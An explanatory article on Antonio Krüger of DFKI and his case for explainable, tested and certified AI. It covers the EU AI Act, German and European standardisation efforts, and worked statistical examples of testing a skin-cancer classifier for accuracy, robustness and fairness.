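# Antonio Krüger on trustworthy AI, testing and certification

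## Who Krüger is and why he wants AI to be tested

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He argues that people will allow AI to be used in critical decisions only when a system can explain its results, perform reliably and pass tests that lead to a certificate. His field is human-machine interaction, the study of how a person and a computer share a task. According to his profile on DFKI's website, he received his doctorate from Saarland University in 1999, has been a professor there since 2009, and also directs DFKI's department for cognitive assistants.

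He has also advised politicians as a member of the inquiry commission on AI of the Bundestag, the German parliament. He represents Germany on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, so its findings are not Krüger's own.

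DFKI was founded in 1988 as a non-profit public-private partnership. Its 27 research departments are funded by public grants and development contracts from industry, according to DFKI's *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie*, a brochure from about autumn 2024. The federal research ministry, four German states and several technology companies are represented on its supervisory board. Krüger, who calls for AI to be tested, therefore runs an organisation that develops it for paying clients. This gives him practical knowledge of the problem and also an interest in how strict the rules turn out to be.

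### A hairdryer and a law

Four terms recur in this debate, and a hairdryer can illustrate the differences. A *standard* is a document, agreed in a standards body, that turns a general requirement ("the appliance must be safe") into something a person can check, such as a maximum temperature for the casing when hair blocks the air inlet. A *test* involves blocking the inlet and measuring that temperature. *Conformity assessment* is the whole procedure, including paperwork, that shows whether the product meets its requirements. For a hairdryer sold in the EU, the manufacturer may carry it out alone. In *certification*, an independent body examines the hairdryer and confirms in writing that it meets the stated requirements. A product can therefore pass tests and be sold legally without anyone outside the company having examined it.

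For AI, the requirements come from the AI Act, the EU regulation in force since 1 August 2024, and are stricter for riskier uses. The Council of the EU describes four risk levels. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and some kinds of facial recognition. High-risk uses, including transport, recruitment and the granting of loans, are legal under strict requirements. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must meet transparency requirements, such as telling users that a machine produced what they are reading. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and video games, are exempt from the Act's rules. *Risk levels*, a guide by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists systems for health, energy and the assessment of welfare benefits as strictly regulated. It notes that the four levels apply only to AI systems, meaning finished applications. General-purpose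 models, on which many applications run, have separate rules.

Krüger's argument is mostly about the high-risk level. A film recommendation can be wrong without much harm. A diagnosis can't.

### From the doctor's explanation to the certificate

At a press briefing on German AI research in March 2021, Krüger argued that AI systems need to explain their results better (transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021). He said that when AI is a tool that assists a person, there is always the question of how far the person can trust it, and that this trust is harder to secure when the help is more complex. He gave the example of a radiologist or family doctor who uses an AI tool to reach a diagnosis and then has to explain the reasons for it to the patient. The doctor can do this only if the system can explain its "decisions", a word Krüger immediately changed to "results".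 He considered better explanations necessary because users would not build up trust without them, and would not accept or use systems they did not trust.

In this early version, trust is an attitude that determines whether a doctor will adopt the tool. Krüger did not ask whether the tool would deserve that trust, and he did not mention tests or certificates. His other contributions that morning dealt with funding, European cooperation, computing infrastructure, military research and the shortage of women in the field.

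A year later, Krüger (2022) considered AI from the user's perspective in an article for a supplement to the business newspaper Handelsblatt (*KI-Standort Deutschland*). He compared AI with electricity. People don't need to understand a power station to use a hairdryer, but they do need to know how to handle the hairdryer. Similarly, most users of dictation software do not care how their phone produces the text. They know what they said, so they can judge the result and decide whether to send it. Krüger calls this the human in the loop, meaning a person in the decision chain who can approve or veto.

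The comparison does not hold for a self-driving car, which has to steer and brake in real time and cannot wait for a person to decide. Passengers can only rely on the "digital chauffeur". Krüger likens their trust to that of train passengers, who hope that the driver is alert and competent. The car's passengers are worse off, though, because a machine has no self-interest, while a train driver wants to avoid a crash in which he or she would probably be the first victim.

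Krüger does not state the general rule behind these two cases, so this is a reconstruction. The dictation user can judge the output and stop it, while the passenger can do neither in time. When users lack these protections, their confidence has to rest on something established beforehand by someone who can check what they cannot. The train example supports this reading better than it supports Krüger's own explanation of it. Passengers rely on driving examinations, signalling systems and inspected brakes, usually without ever thinking about them, rather than on the driver's self-interest.

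The doctor from 2021 falls between the two cases, which makes medicine hard. Doctors can veto the tool's output because nothing happens to the patient until they act. But a doctor who cannot tell whether the tool is right has no good way of deciding when to veto. On this reading, explanation is supposed to make the doctor more like the person dictating a message, who can see when the output is wrong.

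If the assurance has to come from elsewhere, somebody must supply it, and Krüger closes the 2022 article with demands on five groups.

- Researchers should work harder on systems that reach a guaranteed level of performance and that users can understand. He adds that a tool is easier to explain if it reached its result in an explainable way to begin with.
- Developers should comply with standards and reliability guarantees in a way that others can trace.
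- Businesses should put useful customer information ahead of the next quarter's sales, and advertise a feature only once the mature product can deliver it.
- Users should try the systems out and gain experience of their own.
- Lawmakers should set clear targets and realistic timetables, and should not let rules made for present problems obstruct future inventions.

The article supports certification procedures, but none of the five groups on this list has the job of examining someone else's system. Someone has to do that for developers' compliance to be "traceable". Who it should be is a separate dispute, and the AI Act has its own rules on it.

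Krüger explicitly links explanation to certification in *The AI companion*, an undated interview in Diplomatisches Magazin. The interview probably took place between September 2021, when the German share index grew to forty companies, and June 2023, when the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, because Krüger mentions the "DAX 40" and says that the Parliament is "currently debating" the Act. He describes joint work with the French institute Inria on "Trusted AI", DFKI's name for its research on systems that come with guarantees about how they function. The aim, he says, is AI that users can understand, that works reliably and explains its results, and that offers a guarantee of how it functions. He says such systems would be "certifiable", and people could then use them for critical decisions. A guarantee in this sense is a checkable statement about how a system will behave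 under stated conditions, backed by a proof or test results, and a certifier needs something of that kind to certify.

In the same interview he says that the final decision remains a task for humans. A doctor can make that decision, but by his own account there is no time for a human to do so in the car, so the guarantee matters more for the car than for the doctor's tool.

### Language models, and what closed access prevents

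By 2024 his concern was large language models. In his editorial for the DFKI brochure, he lists the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, explainability, robustness and human control, and writes that current technology meets them only to a limited extent. In his longer article in the brochure, he gives GPT-4 as an example of a tool that is already widespread but hard to use where safety matters, as in medicine or the courts, because outsiders often have no access to a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), training data, training methods or the settings used when it runs. He concludes that companies need practical tools, standards, and procedures for testing and certification, and that someone has to assess trustworthiness throughout a system's life, not only before launch.

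This explanation is only partly right, because a model can be opaque without being closed. Simon Ostermann, a DFKI computational linguist interviewed in the brochure, says that the technology is a black box and that many vendors also withhold information that would help outsiders study it. Publishing a model's parameters removes the secrecy but not the opacity, since a doctor could not use billions of numbers as an explanation. Access can also be partial. Georg Rehm and Patrick Schramowski point out in the same brochure that Meta and Mistral make models openly available without documenting the training data.

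An examiner can still test a closed model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. But the examiner cannot easily find out whether the questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. The access problem Krüger names is a good argument for disclosure to testers, but a weaker argument that closed models cannot meet the requirements at all. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the greater capability of newer models does not by itself give testers access to the training data.

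Krüger has since repeated this concern and proposed broader remedies. When the first full edition of the AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, he told DFKI that he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems, which could have a "creeping influence on society" as they became part of everyday life. He suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning from data with formally written knowledge about the world, to make AI more reliable. A year later, in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), he complained that there was still no "airbag for AI", a mechanism that reliably protects people before major damage occurs, and called for a German AI safety institute to watch the technology and advise the government.

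Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, and formally announced it on 31 August. Crediting Krüger with the decision would overstate his role. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) traces it to a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024, and researchers at DFKI and elsewhere had drawn up their own detailed concept. The institute starts as a virtual body that draws on two existing agencies, has no regulatory powers, and concentrates at first on the most advanced models. It meets his call for advice to the government, but hospitals will have to look elsewhere to find out whether they can rely on a particular diagnostic tool.

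### Does an explanation make trust deserved?

Krüger claimed in 2021 that people will not trust a system that cannot explain itself. That does not settle whether they should trust one that can. If an explanation raises doctors' confidence in a tool by the same amount whether the tool is right or wrong, it increases trust without protecting patients.

Experiments suggest that this can happen. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a case very close to Krüger's example. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory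 failure and an AI's predictions about the cause. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations should have alerted the clinicians to the problem, but mostly did not.

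*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, is more encouraging for Krüger. It reports five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. As in the dictation case, the user has to be able to check the result easily. An explanation helps if it makes that possible, which a shaded patch on an X-ray may not do, even for a professional. Mazes are very different from medicine, so the studies show that explanations can help under good conditions, but not how often hospitals offer those conditions.

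The 2026 AI Safety Report, as DFKI summarises it, points to evidence that doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and less able to detect tumours. This suggests that keeping a human in the loop with a veto may protect patients less over time, because doctors can lose the skill they need to use the veto well if they don't practise it.

A system that nobody can explain can, in principle, deserve trust if it has passed good tests. Krüger's own dictation example implies this. The software is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it, but they are right to rely on it because they can see how often it gets the words right. A test does the same checking in advance, over many cases, for people who cannot do it themselves. Medicine has long worked this way. Researchers still dispute how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but patients are reasonable to accept them because of trials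 and long experience.

But a test result is a rate under stated conditions. Suppose a tool finds 95 of 100 tumours on scans from one hospital. That doesn't show how well it will work with another hospital's scanner, or whether it will miss a particular patient's tumour. Explanations can help here, though perhaps for a different audience from the one Krüger had in mind in 2021. If the marked region on the X-ray turns out to be a label in the corner of the image, an examiner learns that the good score came from the wrong feature and will probably not carry over to other hospitals. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis also needs a reason for it, which a success rate doesn't provide. So explanation matters, but it seems neither enough for deserved trust nor always necessary for it. Of Krüger's conditions, reliability, shown by testing, matters most. His own emphasis has moved in that direction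 since 2021.

### Rules he wants and rules he fears

Testing costs money, and companies will often skip it unless a law or a customer requires it. For years, Krüger has supported regulating AI while warning against going too far. In the 2022 article, he calls the AI Act's special certification procedures for high-risk systems really good news for Europe, so long as they protect users by requiring developers to be more transparent. He expects transparent AI to become a mark of European products, much as data protection has. But he also warns that unduly restricting innovation by law would be a "disaster" for Europe's knowledge economy. Visser (2022) interviewed him that August in *Antonio Krüger*. The headline has him saying that regulation must not stifle innovation, and in the summary below it he grants that the AI Act could make Europe a pioneer worldwide.

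In the Diplomatisches Magazin interview he also supports strong regulation of facial recognition in public spaces and an international ban on the use of AI in autonomous weapons. In April 2023 he argued in Table.Media's *DFKI CEO* (2023) that the EU should not make rules alone and would have to get at least the United States on board, "possibly even China". By January 2025 he was asking DFKI's readers for more investment in safety-relevant technology, so that Europe would not rely on regulation alone to contain the risks. He also made a commercial case for strictness at a Berlin technology fair, where, according to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*, he said that companies which concentrate on trustworthy AI would gain from regulatory certainty and growing demand abroad.

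The two positions are compatible, but Krüger gives no way to measure what counts as "unduly". His 2024 article in the DFKI brochure comes closest to a usable criterion. He writes that companies have to introduce AI without knowing exactly what the AI Act will mean for them, and that the remedy is to derive checkable standards and sound test procedures from the general requirements. Ideally, development, law and technical implementation would keep in step. On this view, whether a requirement is tolerable depends less on how strict it is than on whether a company can find out if it has met it.

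The EU has since run into this problem. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, part of the reason was that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards before the requirements applied, and the standards were not finished.

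## Turning general requirements into standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which is too vague to test directly. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing when its inputs are noisy, unusual or manipulated. To test a tumour detector for robustness, someone must first decide which disturbances count (blurred scans, an older scanner, deliberately altered images), how strong they should be, and how many more tumours the detector may miss before it fails the test. Two competent testers who decide these things differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same product, so a standard settles them in advance.

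### From "accurate" to a pass mark

The steps are easier to follow in the case of accuracy, because DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes a worked example on machine translation. DIN is Germany's national standards body, and DKE covers electrical engineering and information technology. The example predates the AI Act, but writing a standard for Article 15 requires the same steps.

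"Accurate" first needs a criterion, something a tester can observe. For translation, a common one is how closely the machine's text matches a human translation of the same original. The test method is a score called BLEU. The tester works out what share of the machine's words also appear in the human version, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these shares are p1 to p4, the score is

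BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where B is 1, or less than 1 if the machine's text is shorter than the human one. An exact match scores 100. The pass mark then depends on how much harm a bad translation could do.

| Use of the translation | Pass mark | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Private emails and chats | none | none |
| Public news portals | above 35 | disclosure to regulators, later checks |
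| Technical operating manuals | above 40 | also approval before use |
| Contracts and medical letters | above 45 | continuous supervision |
| Testimony in court | no score is enough | complete or partial ban |

Two testers with the same texts will now get the same result, but that result may still be wrong. Suppose the human translation reads "The patient must not take this drug with alcohol" and the machine leaves out "not". All eight of the machine's words appear in the human version, as do six of its seven word pairs, four of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. With the penalty for being one word short, the sentence scores about 61, well above the pass mark for medical letters. Testers normally calculate BLEU over a large set of texts, where one such sentence would hardly change the score. A standard for medical letters would therefore need a second criterion,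 perhaps a limit on errors that reverse the meaning.

To test robustness also, a tester could put typing errors into one word in twenty of the original texts, run the translation again, and fail the system if its score drops by more than three points. These numbers are invented, and a committee would have to agree on real ones.

### The German roadmap and DFKI's part in it

In November 2018 the German government adopted an AI strategy with twelve fields of action. The tenth was "Set standards", under which the government promised to develop a roadmap with DIN. Such a roadmap lists existing standards, identifies gaps and recommends how to fill them, but contains no standards of its own.

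According to DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019), the economics ministry, DIN and representatives of industry, politics, science and civil society founded an 18-member steering group on 1 August 2019. Wolfgang Wahlster, Chief Executive Advisor of DFKI, headed it, though the membership list gives his affiliation as the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the research ministry had set up. Krüger was not a member, and Jana Koehler sat on the group for DFKI.

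Around 300 experts in seven working groups wrote the first edition, which appeared in November 2020. The groups covered basic topics, ethics, quality and certification, IT security, industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. Nobody from DFKI led a group. Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and Daniel Loevenich of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) headed the group on quality, conformity assessment and certification.

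Their chapter explains why ordinary software tests are not enough for learning systems. Testers can check the source code of a rule-based program with established methods, sometimes including mathematical proof. A learning system works statistically and will not be right every time, so a test has to define how much accuracy is sufficient, and other safeguards have to cover the remaining cases. A test result can also become outdated, because the world may change in ways that no longer fit the system's training or the system may go on learning after the test. DIN and DKE suggested controlled updates, continuous monitoring or a human supervisor, but noted that researchers were still working out which measurements to monitor.

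The first edition's main proposal on certification was a national implementation programme called "Trusted AI", to begin as soon as possible and "with the highest priority". This was a plan for a certification scheme, distinct from DFKI's research with Inria of the same name. Experts would try out test methods on real applications, derive standards from the results and take those standards to international bodies. DIN and DKE hoped the scheme would be the first of its kind in the world.

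The programme was to include *product testing*, which checks whether a system has the properties its maker promises, and *management system testing*, which examines how the organisation behind it works. A hospital needs to know which kind of testing a certificate refers to, because a company with excellent procedures can still sell a weak product.

The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* appeared in December 2022. More than 570 experts took part, and the number of subject areas rose to nine. The European Commission had by then proposed the AI Act, and the first of the roadmap's six recommendations was a conformity assessment and certification programme that would make the Act's requirements "objectively verifiable". The plan was more specific than in the first edition. It called for the federal government to fund a certification procedure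 that fitted Germany's existing testing system, as well as research on uncertainty in neural networks, explainability, certifying the test tools themselves and combining separate test results. The standards bodies and the BSI would manage the programme together. A separate recommendation dealt with medical systems that keep learning, so that each improvement would not require a new assessment of the entire system.

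DIN and DKE list Krüger, for DFKI, among the 17 members of this edition's Coordination Group, which had replaced the steering group in May 2021 and was responsible for the roadmap's content and strategic direction. The group adopted the recommendations by consensus with the heads of the working groups, so Krüger shares responsibility for them, although his membership doesn't show which ideas were his. Wahlster was also a member and signed the foreword with DIN's chairman. Christian Müller of DFKI led the mobility group with a Fraunhofer researcher, and Georg Rehm and Kinga Schumacher of DFKI belonged to a supporting group of experts. Poretschkin and Loevenich again led the work on certification.

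### What became of the recommendations

DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) counts 83 needs for action in the roadmap's first edition, 46 of them addressed to standards bodies. For the second edition, DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) counts 122 needs, 88 of them for standards bodies, as of 4 December 2024. DIN sorts these 88 into six categories of progress, from untouched to completed. The largest category holds 35%, so DIN and its partners had completed at most that share two years after the second edition was published.

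Recruitment went faster. By April 2024 DIN had brought 247 AI specialists into standards work for the second edition, and by December there were 346. Only 85 of these had joined standards committees, and the others worked in less formal groups.

The work that followed was smaller than the national certification programme that the experts had twice made their top priority. For the first edition, DIN lists a single project under "Trusted AI", the research project *Zertifizierte KI* ("Certified AI"). For the second, it lists a project called AICRIS and a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. Certification needs work of this kind, but ISO/IEC 42006 is about audits of organisations rather than tests of products.

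DIN SPECs were a more tangible result. A small group can agree on these specifications faster than on a full standard. DIN SPEC 92001-3 deals with explainability, 92005 with measuring uncertainty in machine learning, and 92006 with requirements for AI testing tools. Another covers fairness in financial applications. Companies can follow them voluntarily, but they do not bring the legal advantage of a harmonised standard.

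Uncertainty shows why a specification is useful even where everyone agrees on the aim. In principle, every output of a learned model comes with some degree of confidence, but DIN and DKE pointed out in 2020 that the valid figure is not directly visible in complex models. If a detector gives each of 1,000 scans a 90% chance of showing a tumour, about 900 of them should show one. If only 600 do, the figure misleads doctors who rely on it. To measure uncertainty properly, the developer has to compare the stated confidence with known outcomes, and do so again when the system is used on a different kind of patient. Someone also has to decide what happens when confidence is low; in a car, for example, the driver might have to take the wheel. A reliable confidence figure would also help Krüger's doctor, who has to know when to overrule the tool.

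### The European standards arrive late

The standards that matter most for the AI Act are European. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of DIN and DKE, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The European Commission describes the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, the committee drafts it, and the Commission checks the text against the law. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.

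The first result, EN 18286, came in July 2026. It sets out how a provider of AI systems should run its quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). So the first harmonised standard for the AI Act is also about management systems. It can require a company to have a procedure for testing robustness, but it doesn't specify how robust a tumour detector must be.

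Other standards were still drafts when they went out to CEN's national members for comment in May 2026. One was CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft on cybersecurity went out on 7 May, more than eight months late (CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026)). The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went out on 28 May, more than fifteen months late (CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026)).

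In 2024, Krüger hoped that development, law and technical practice would keep pace with one another, but they have not. The AI Act had been in force for almost two years when its first standard appeared. The European Union says that late standards and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment have made compliance more burdensome than expected. Postponing the high-risk requirements brought the law closer to technical practice, but AI developers did not wait for either. The second roadmap's examples of large models, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, are now several generations old.

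### Who chooses the pass mark

An expert can explain how to calculate a BLEU score, but can't calculate whether a score of 45 is good enough for a medical letter. That depends on how many mistranslated letters patients should have to accept in return for quick, cheap translation, and patients have at least as much right to decide that as the people who build the software.

Industry has been strongly represented in the groups where such choices come up. Going by the membership list, nine of the 18 founding members of Wahlster's steering group came from companies or business associations. One represented the TÜV inspection companies, which sell testing and certification. The group included one think tank but no trade union or consumer group. The balance had improved by 2022, when the Coordination Group included the union IG Metall and the civil society organisation Superrr Lab, alongside seven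 members from business.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the setting of AI standards. It wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committees' minutes made public. It argues that the rules on openness for law should apply to harmonised standards, because it reads a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, as making those standards part of EU law.

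The European Commission answers that it has seven officials observing the committee, that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved smaller firms and societal groups, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation. These are real checks, but they give limited control over where a standard sets the pass mark. The Commission says that it may not interfere with technical content if a standard fits the law, and many different pass marks will fit where the law requires only what is "appropriate". Its officials had also told the campaigners that they held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the balance among them. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's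 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Defenders of the system reply that anyone can take part. DIN and DKE wrote in 2020 that in standards work "it is not the larger party that decides, but the consensus". Consensus protects a small participant who attends, but drafting takes years, and a corporation can pay someone to attend while a patients' group usually can't. DIN and DKE partly conceded this in the second edition, which describes the social side of AI as underrepresented in standards work and asks policymakers to promote a better balance. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Including more small companies would help reduce the dominance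 of large ones, but it wouldn't address the shortage of people who speak for patients.

The better defence of standards is that they make the law usable. Parliament cannot set a pass mark for every kind of AI system, and without a standard each company decides for itself what "appropriate" means, usually without oversight. That is a good reason to have standards, but not to let a standards committee make every choice in them. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are missing. The roadmap's experts disliked this option in 2022 because they thought it would make too little use of industry's expertise, but it would at least leave the choice of pass mark to an institution that answers to Parliament. Committees could still define the technical measurements, and where they also set the pass mark, they could publish who took part and what kinds of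 error they expect to get through.

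## How DFKI tests whether an AI system can be relied on

In its TrustifAI project, DFKI develops quality criteria and test methods for AI, particularly for high-risk systems, and tries them out on five practical applications. One detects skin cancer with a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The images come from a dermatoscope, the lighted magnifier that doctors hold against a mole. According to DFKI's *TrustifAI*, the other four deal with intubation risks, tumour treatment, demand for ambulances and the training of psychotherapists.

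TrustifAI belonged to MISSION KI, a federal initiative that acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering, ran from May 2023 to December 2025. The science news service idw puts the federal funding at €32 million. In November 2025 the initiative published a voluntary quality standard. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists VDE, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS as its developers. The standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it would not normally cover a tool for diagnosing cancer.

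The OECD's *MISSION KI* describes the procedure, which starts with the company rating how much protection its application needs on each criterion. The need for non-discrimination, for example, would be high for a skin classifier and low for software that distributes electricity. The company then grades its own evidence from A to D, and where the need is high, only an A passes. Passing means that the documented measures appear appropriate. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, so a skin classifier could earn an A on every criterion without anyone knowing how many melanomas it misses.

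Finding that out requires a statistical test, and DFKI's project page gives no test results for any of the five cases. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed public method from Austria, an audit catalogue that the inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz have developed since 2019. The paper also describes the mistakes their auditors typically find.

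### Which patients, which camera

The examiner first needs a definition of where, on whom and with what equipment a clinic will use the classifier. It might cover adults whom a family doctor has referred to a German dermatology clinic with a suspicious mole, which the clinic photographs with one of three named dermatoscopes. The definition also has to explain how to draw a case at random from this group, so that someone else can repeat the test. The Austrian list of typical mistakes includes testing a system only on data from German-speaking countries and then selling it across Europe.

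The equipment used in a test also matters. DFKI has built SkinDoc, a prototype app that assesses ordinary smartphone photos, but a good result on those photos would give a clinic little evidence of how well it could assess dermatoscope images. According to DFKI's *SkinDoc* (2025), the app checks the picture, marks the relevant areas on a heat map and analyses the mole's symmetry. DFKI says SkinDoc sets a new standard for AI in high-risk areas by including various explanation methods, but the announcement gives no detection rate.

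The next step is to set the criteria, which should follow from the possible harm. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy. The classifier needs a separate pass mark for each kind of error, because a program that calls every mole a melanoma will never miss one. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If one mole in fifty is a melanoma, a program that always answers "harmless" is 98% accurate but misses every melanoma.

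The examiner then draws the test cases at random, out of the developers' sight. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that the cases must be drawn after training, and that a fixed test set cannot work for certification because information about it would eventually leak into the training process. Fresh cases are expensive to collect. If one mole in fifty is a melanoma, an examiner would need about 40,000 randomly chosen moles to get 800 melanomas. Sampling confirmed melanomas separately costs less, provided the report states that this was done and calculates the false alarm rate from a proper sample of harmless moles.

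### When 93% does not show 90%

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from DFKI. Suppose the classifier must detect at least 90% of melanomas, and in a test it finds 186 of 200, or 93%. This result is above the threshold but not conclusive, because a classifier with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would find 186 or more about 9% of the time by chance.

The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n the number of melanomas and z = 1.96, its limits are

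(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 186 out of 200, the interval runs from about 88.6% to 95.8%. Because it includes rates below 90%, the test has not shown whether the classifier meets the requirement. If the classifier finds 744 out of 800, the rate is again 93%, but the interval is now about 91.0% to 94.6%, and the classifier meets the requirement.

The examiner should choose the statistical method before seeing the data, because a company that could choose afterwards would presumably pick one its system had passed. Schweighofer and colleagues use a one-sided test, which checks only whether the rate of correct results exceeds the requirement. They calculate that 188 correct results out of 200 are enough to show a rate above 90%. But the same result would fail under the Wilson interval, which starts at 89.8%.

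Even the result from 800 melanomas is misleading if the test cases are poorly chosen. If only 40 of them were on darker skin and the classifier found 26 of those, the overall result could hide how often it misses melanomas on darker skin. The result would also be inflated if 300 of the 800 images showed patients whose other images were in the training data, and the classifier got all 300 right because it had in effect memorised them.

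| Constructed test result | Detection rate | 95% interval | At least 90% shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All melanomas: 744 of 800 | 93.0% | 91.0–94.6% | yes |
| Lighter skin only: 718 of 760 | 94.5% | 92.6–95.9% | yes |
| Darker skin only: 26 of 40 | 65.0% | 49.5–77.9% | no |
| Without the 300 leaked images: 444 of 500 | 88.8% | 85.7–91.3% | no |

This classifier would find only about 80% of the melanomas at a clinic where half of them were on darker skin. heise online's *Hannover Messe* reports that real diagnostic models are less reliable for young people and people with darker skin because dermatological training data contain far fewer images of them. DFKI's MedGenAI project generates artificial images to fill the gap. These may well improve training, but they are a poor substitute for real cases in testing, because a generator trained on few images of melanomas on dark skin may get them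 wrong in the same way as the classifier.

Leaks also happen in practice. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a well-known pneumonia detector. Its developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data. Performance fell when the developers corrected the split.

### Robustness, fairness and change

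A robustness test repeats the measurement under worse conditions, such as blur, poor lighting or hair across the mole. The Austrian auditors want real images of these conditions and consider it a mistake when developers only simulate them with filters. They also require a separate test with inputs outside the classifier's domain, such as a photo of a tattoo, which the system should detect as out of domain and pass to a doctor. Deliberately manipulated images need their own test because random sampling almost never produces them.

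For fairness, the examiner has to choose between definitions that generally cannot all hold at once. "Statistical parity" would require the classifier to flag the same share of moles in every group. That makes little sense here, because melanoma is more common on lighter skin. "Equal opportunity" fits better:

P(flagged | melanoma, lighter skin) = P(flagged | melanoma, darker skin)

The constructed classifier clearly violates this, with 94.5% against 65%.

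After launch, the clinic may buy a new camera or start seeing different patients. Biopsy results arrive late, and patients whose moles look harmless may never have a biopsy, so the clinic also has to monitor the incoming images. Schweighofer and colleagues use a mathematical bound for this. If the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same, the average error cannot change by more than the distance between the old and new distributions of images. Suppose a new camera takes one in ten of the melanoma images. The detection rate can then fall by at most ten percentage points. That could still mean a drop from 93% to 83%, so a detected shift is a reason to check performance again on new cases with known diagnoses.

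Retraining can repair the damage, but it invalidates the old test result. Repeating the test after each update increases the chance that some version will pass by luck. If ten versions all have a true rate of exactly 90%, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Examiners can avoid this problem by fixing a total error allowance in advance and dividing it among the updates.

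### What the classifier bases its results on

DFKI's published experiments on skin lesions are about explaining an AI system's decisions. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) examined whether a neural network used the same visual features as dermatologists. The RECOD lab in Brazil had trained the network on 9,640 images to tell apart melanomas, ordinary moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths).

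Inside the network, each image becomes a long list of numbers. The researchers took images in which experts had marked a feature, such as irregular streaks, along with images that lacked it, and calculated the flat boundary that best separated the two groups of lists. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the feature's *concept activation vector*. Moving an image's numbers a little in that direction is roughly like adding irregular streaks to the image. The researchers then calculated

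TCAV score = melanoma images whose melanoma score rises / all melanoma images

A result above 0.5 means the feature tends to count towards melanoma. They did the same for the other two diagnoses. Their marked images came from two public collections, one with 200 images and one from which they used 823. They repeated the calculation 20 times for each feature and compared the results with those for 50 random directions.

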